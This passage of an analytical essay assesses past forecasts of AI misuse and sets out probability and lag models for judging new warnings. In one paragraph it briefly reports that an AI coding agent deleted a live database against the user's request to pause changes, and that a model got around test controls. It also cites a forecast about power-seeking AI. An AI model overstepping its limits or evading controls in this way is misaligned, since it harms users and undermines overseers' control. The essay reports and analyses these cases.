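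Slow adoption explains the errors in predictions about robotaxis well, but it is a poor explanation for those about phishing. It explains the errors about autonomous weapons fairly well, because armies are large organisations with procurement rules and commanders who distrust unreliable weapons.

The second explanation is that the warnings were right but early, because the technology of 2018 wasn't good enough and harm followed quickly once it was. Most of the 13 late successes fit this explanation, since they cluster in the few years after ChatGPT. But any failed warning can be called early. If someone claims that *Slaughterbots* is merely ahead of its time, nobody can refute it. The explanation can be tested only if someone specifies what is missing, as the National Academies did in 2018 when it listed the obstacles to biological weapons. People can then see whether harm follows once an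 obstacle is removed.

The third explanation is that the warnings prevented the harm by prompting people to defend themselves. This can happen, and it would mean that the more effective a warning was, the less accurate it would look. It has little support here, since the platforms' rules on deepfakes came after the quiet 2018 midterms, other groups replicated GPT-2 anyway, and governments never banned autonomous weapons. Much of the defence that works against hackers was also a response to attacks rather than to forecasts of them. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and that better patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws reduced the danger afterwards.

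Biology is the most plausible exception. AI companies built safeguards against biological misuse before any known attack, but there is no public evidence that the safeguards have stopped one.

### What evidence would decide

The explanations imply different gaps between the release of a good tool and its misuse. If diffusion is the cause, the gap should be long even after a cheap and capable tool is on sale, and longer for armies and large gangs than for individuals. If the warnings were simply early, the gap should be short, and attackers who tried the older tools should have failed. The first criminal chatbots appeared eight months after ChatGPT, which suggests the warnings about phishing were early. But Trend Micro and its partners found no AI-driven malware in 2020, so there is little sign that attackers tried the older tools and failed. They may have seen no reason to try because they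 had cheap substitutes.

Prevention would leave other evidence: records of blocked attempts, more harm in places with weaker defences, and a rise in harm when a defence lapses. States and countries adopted deepfake laws at different times, so their elections could be compared, but there are so few documented cases that one more or one fewer would change the result. Defences that only delay harm are also difficult to assess, because a warning that postpones a harm by three years leaves the same record as a warning that was three years early. For example, National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that limiting access to advanced models may slow the spread of offensive capabilities but is unlikely to last.

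The absence of a harm can be weak evidence that effective defences were in place. Suppose a threat has a 40% chance of materialising without new defences and a 20% chance with them, and an observer gives even odds that the defences exist. If nothing happens, the probability that they exist rises only from 50% to 57% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)). If four such threats all failed to materialise, it would rise to 76%, provided the threats were independent and the defences covered either all of them or none.

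Four warnings failed at their deadlines and have still not come true. Three of them concern drones or other robots, so they are closer to two independent cases than to four. The table gives lags for only four technologies, and the starting date for one of those is disputed. Slow diffusion can't explain everything, because voice cloning and criminal chatbots spread too quickly, but there is too little data to tell how much of the remaining delay was due to weak technology and how much to attackers who were satisfied with their existing methods.

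## Adjusting present-day forecasts for past errors

The causes of past delays remain uncertain, but people still have to decide how seriously to take new warnings. Of the 33 warnings from 2015 to 2020 that had a clear verdict at their deadlines, 16 had come true at least in limited form. Simply halving every new probability on that basis would be a mistake, because the old forecasters went wrong in different ways and some of their errors may not recur.

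### Four parts of a forecast

A forecast that AI will soon enable some harm combines four claims: the capability will exist, someone will use it for this purpose, the use will succeed, and people will recognise that AI was involved. If each probability is conditional on the one before, multiplying them gives the chance of a recorded incident:

P(recorded incident) = P(capability) × P(use, given capability) × P(success, given use) × P(recognition, given success)

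If a forecast needs four things to happen, and their probabilities are 80%, 50%, 60% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole forecast has about a 17% chance of coming true, even though each part is at least as likely as not. For the whole to reach 50%, four equally likely parts would each need a probability of about 84%. The whole forecast also can't be more likely than its least likely part. Someone who in June 2018 gave a 30% chance that anybody would make a deepfake of a candidate that year could not consistently have bet at even odds that one would get 2 million views.

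| Part | An older prediction that had trouble with it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tailored phishing by AI | Software that could research and write to strangers came years later |
| Use | Deepfakes in the 2018 and 2020 American elections | The tools existed, but ordinary editing was easier |
| Success | Ransomware with tens of millions of paying victims | One criminal using Claude extorted at least 17 organisations |
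| Recognition | Gartner's 30% of "AI cyberattacks" | Few companies could detect or count such attacks |

The most common mistake was to treat a demonstration as settling both what a technology could do and how people would use it. Forecasts about deepfakes and autonomous weapons erred mainly on use, while those about phishing and hacking erred more often on capability.

Splitting a forecast into conditions that must all hold can also make a danger look too small. A sceptic can keep adding conditions, and ten conditions at 80% each bring the combined probability down to about 11%. These conditions also describe only one route to the harm, so it is safer to define a capability by its effect than by a technique. An example of an effect is writing a convincing message to a stranger.

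Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about AI risk, cites a well-known forecast of this kind by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith about AI systems that seek power in unintended ways and do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars by 2070. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that such systems become feasible, 80% that people have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions are much harder to build, and 65% that some of the systems then do the damage. Multiplying these gives about 14%. Adding ten percentage points to each would raise the result to 25%, so modest disagreements about the parts can nearly double it.

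### Adding the delay

The probability of use depends on how much time people have. Suppose that once a capability exists, the chance that someone first uses it for harm is the same in every month. The lag then follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that nothing has happened yet halves with every median lag that passes. If the median lag is *m* years, the chance of a first incident within *t* years is

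1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

With a median of six years, the chance within two years is 1 − 2^(−2/6) = 1 − 0.794, or about 21%. With a median of two years it is 1 − 2^(−1), or 50%.

| Median lag | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 11% | 21% | 44% |
| 2 years | 29% | 50% | 82% |
| 8 months | 65% | 88% | 99% |

Most of the older harms took between three and eight years to go from a demonstration to a documented case, and six years is a rough figure for them. The first criminal chatbots appeared eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The typical lag now might be two years, but that is only a guess.

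These figures assume that someone will eventually use the capability. Suppose a tool already exists and there is an 80% chance that criminals will ever adopt it. Suppose also that half of their attempts succeed and that investigators recognise AI's role in 90% of the successes. The chance of a recorded incident within two years is then about 7% with a six-year median lag (0.8 × 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.9) and 18% with a two-year lag. Misjudging the lag alone can therefore make a forecast wrong by a factor of more than two.

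The exponential curve is convenient but not very realistic. It treats the tenth year of waiting like the first, whereas tools usually become easier to use over time. A long wait may also mean that nobody wants the tool. There are too few documented lags to justify a more elaborate curve, and the choice of starting date matters more. Counting from the 2016 phishing demonstration gives a lag of seven or eight years, while counting from ChatGPT gives less than one. The count should start when someone with ordinary skills can get a working tool.

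### Has deployment friction fallen?

The choice between a six-year and a two-year lag depends on whether deployment friction has fallen since 2020. Deployment friction is the cost, skill requirements, unreliability and legal limits that keep people from using a demonstrated capability. There is good evidence that it has fallen for people who need only a computer.

Most organisations now have some AI tools, and spending on AI has risen. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, cited by the World Internet Conference, nearly nine in ten respondents, from 97 countries, said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later. Forecasters who were unusually confident about AI progress had expected $16 billion.

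AI agents are less common than AI in general. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. Those figures are more than a year old, and one small project is enough for a company to count as a user. Still, they suggest that many organisations had access to agents before they had worked out how to rely on them.

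The lag can disappear when AI systems cause harm by their own actions. In July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause all changes. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had affected real outside systems during tests. In OpenAI's case, a model got around the controls, while Anthropic had misconfigured the test environments. None of these incidents required anyone to decide to deploy a harmful product.

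The World Internet Conference also gives reasons to expect continued friction. It describes frontier AI as not yet stable or reliable enough in complex real-world tasks. Models carried out multi-step attacks by themselves on practice networks with no active defences, but as of July 2026 they could not complete a whole attack on a well-defended target without help. In the European Union, the only sectors where more than 40% of firms used AI in 2025 were information and communication, and professional and technical services.

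A single lag for every kind of harm therefore makes little sense. A lag of two years or less seems reasonable for fraud, phishing and simple hacking. The older, longer lag still seems about right for hospitals, power companies and most armies, and for attacks that require explosives, laboratories or vehicles.

### What quiet years prove

The absence of incidents so far is stronger evidence that a danger is small if the warning implied frequent incidents rather than rare ones.

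No AI-enabled biological attack was publicly confirmed in the eleven years from 2016 to 2026. If the chance of one is *p* each year, the probability of eleven years without one is (1 − *p*)¹¹, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 0.24. The record therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 24%, and hardly any serious forecaster thought the risk was that high.

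The most detailed recent estimate is far lower. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research group GovAI, gives a central estimate of 0.15% a year for the chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus without advanced AI help. The estimate rises to 1.0% a year if AI passes two thresholds and nobody takes further precautions. AI passes the first if, in a randomised trial, it enables an additional 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. It passes the second if its assistance produces attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory.

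Righetti reached these figures by splitting the risk into stages: how many people are in each group, how many could make a virus, how many would get past the authorities, how many would try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. With AI help, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the added people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

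Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% without AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti puts the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year, averaged over many years with no deaths and a rare year with perhaps millions.

The lack of an attack so far can hardly separate the two estimates:

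| Annual risk | Probability of eleven quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.15% | 98% |
| 1.0% | 90% |
| 24% | 5% |

Someone who initially considered annual risks of 0.15% and 1.0% equally likely should end up only 52% confident in the lower figure (0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90)). Ruling out a risk of 1.0% a year at 95% confidence would take about 300 quiet years. Even the 52% figure gives the quiet years too much weight, because the higher estimate applies only once AI passes the thresholds. The AI systems of 2016 were far below them, and the laboratory trial of 2025 found no gain of the required size.

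Earlier stages are more informative because they should occur more often. Righetti assumes that about one attack in five would become an epidemic. The yearly probability of an attack would then be about 0.75% at the lower estimate and 5% at the higher one. Eleven years without an attack would have a probability of 92% at the lower estimate and 57% at the higher one, which distinguishes the two estimates much better than eleven years without an epidemic. Records of failed attacks and arrests are therefore more informative than the absence of an epidemic, provided that somebody notices the failures.

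Forecasts of the worst outcomes can differ greatly and still all be consistent with what happens. Hadshar reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 0.35% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2030, while superforecasters gave 0.01%. The experts' figure is 35 times higher, but if 2030 passes without such a catastrophe, both groups will have given its absence a probability above 99%.

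### Recent forecasts of AI capability

Warnings from 2015 to 2020 often predicted incidents too early, but recent forecasts have often underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament in 2025, it looked at four results that AI had achieved by then: high scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% probability and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which AI achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

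The four results depended on the same few companies and methods, so they are not independent failures. The forecasters weren't generally pessimistic about technology, since they overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. A test score rises as soon as a company trains a better model, whereas hydrogen needs factories, finance and customers. Climate technology is very different from AI, but these errors resemble those in the AI warnings, where use also lagged behind capability.

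Expert surveys show how quickly a good forecasting record can worsen. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones, and she repeated the survey in 2022. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) graded both surveys. The first panel's forecasts looked well balanced, with six milestones arriving earlier than the median forecast and six later. The panel had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander graded as exactly right.

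The 2022 panel predicted dates that were too late for all nine milestones that had been reached. Eight of them fell outside the experts' 90% ranges, and AI had passed some of them before the survey began. ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey, but the experts had predicted that these would take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many experts were choosing a respectable number of years ahead rather than a specific date. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about halfway between staying fixed and moving the full six years. Wording also made a large difference. In 2016, experts expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when Grace asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2138. Since the panel's opinions were so unstable, its success the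 first time may have been partly luck.

Some forecasters have since adjusted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

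In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 forecasters predicted developments in 2025. Their median forecasts were close on most technical tests and slightly too high on one programming test. They did worse on questions more closely related to harm. They expected a score of 62% on a set of professional hacking problems, but the best model reached 82%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. The forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, so their accuracy doesn't show that experts in general have become better at forecasting AI progress.

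In the spring of 2026, AI was still progressing faster than careful forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the research group METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

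Discounting present-day forecasts because older warnings overestimated use could therefore be a mistake, since the discount doesn't correct a newer tendency to underestimate capability. Suppose a warning implies a 50% chance that the capability will exist, an 80% chance that someone will use it in time and a 50% chance that the attempt will succeed, for a total of 20%. Experience since 2022 might justify raising the first figure to 80%, while the older record might justify reducing the second to 50%. The total would still be 20%, whereas simply halving the forecast would give 10%.

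The errors don't always cancel. If a capability already exists, forecasters have no reason to raise their estimate that it will arrive, and the only remaining doubts are whether people will use it and whether they will succeed. This is now the case for much AI fraud and a good deal of hacking, so evidence about how criminals behave is more useful there than another test score.

### Incident numbers to 2030

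Cebrian and colleagues projected the number of AI incidents and hazards that the OECD would record each month. The number passes 2,500 by 2030 in their worst case and reaches about 1,000 in their middle case. In their best case, strong regulation brings a decline after 2025. They produced the scenarios by exponential smoothing, which extends a past trend and gives more weight to recent months, and they attached no probabilities. Almost no outcome would prove the set wrong, because the three scenarios range from a fall to a fivefold rise.

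The OECD's later change of method makes scoring even harder. Using its current method, the OECD recorded about 225 incidents and hazards a month in 2024, 383 a month in 2025 and at least 575 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Growth from the 2026 level would have to average about 15% a year to reach 1,000 a month by 2030, or about 44% to reach 2,500. The count has recently grown faster than either rate, which seems to favour the worst case.

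But Cebrian and colleagues started from an older series that already exceeded 500 a month in late 2023, so their middle case was roughly a doubling and their worst case a fivefold rise. The 2026 figure is already about 2.6 times the 2024 average, which means the proportional rise in their middle case has come four years early. Comparing raw numbers gives a different verdict from comparing proportions, and neither comparison is exact.

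Either way, the projection concerns the number of reports, not the risk per use. This suits the purpose of Cebrian and colleagues, who wanted to estimate how many reports regulators might have to process.

### A major AI disaster

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, compared with 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters also gave a 25% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, apparently assuming that such an event occurs at all. If so, the experts' overall chance is about 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035. Quoting the 25% without its condition would then overstate the experts' 2031 estimate by more than half.

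These dates roughly match a steady risk of about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of five more years without a disaster is 82%, so reaching 2031 without one would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

The forecasters thought errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks were the most likely sources. An AI error could do damage wherever an infrastructure operator relies on AI, so the main uncertainties are how many operators do so and whether their backups work. There is more reason to doubt that a cyberattack would be deadly enough, because hackers have disrupted water systems and a power station without causing anywhere near 50 deaths. Both kinds of event would be hard to classify, since investigators would have to decide whether AI was the main cause or only played a part.

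Another 2026 survey gives much more alarming figures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no further precautions. They put the chance for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. The definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy.

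That is hard to reconcile with the other panel, which gave about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. Part of the difference may come from the intangible harms, which only Saeri and colleagues included. Part may also come from the averages, since Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%.

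It would also be wrong to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and they did not ask for a joint probability. They describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The survey is better evidence of which risks experts worry about most than of how likely a catastrophe is by 2030. Experts also gave much lower estimates when they assumed practical and cost-effective precautions, with the figure for weapons and cyberattacks falling to 12%.

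### Losses from cybercrime

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a forecast that people can check much sooner. It predicted reported losses from cybercrime in the United States under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. The FBI put these losses at $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
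| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Even in the higher column, the median expert expected growth in losses to slow. Losses doubled in the three years to 2025, and two more doublings at that pace would bring them to about $84 billion in 2031, more than the median forecast. However, experts also gave a one-in-four chance of losses reaching $93 billion or more if AI advanced rapidly.

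Criminals already use AI for fraud, so there is little doubt about capability or use. The difficulty is recognizing which losses involve AI, because the FBI's totals don't separate them out. Losses of $70 billion would therefore match the forecast without showing that AI was responsible.

### Reading a new warning

- What event, by what date, would show that the warning was wrong?
- Is the percentage a probability or a share of people polled, and does it depend on some other event happening first?
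- Can someone with ordinary skills get the tool today, or has only a laboratory demonstrated it?
- Who would use it, and what cheaper method do they have now?
- Would adoption take one person an afternoon or a large organisation several years?
- Who would record the harm, and could they tell that AI was involved?
- If nothing has happened so far, how likely was that even if the warning is right?
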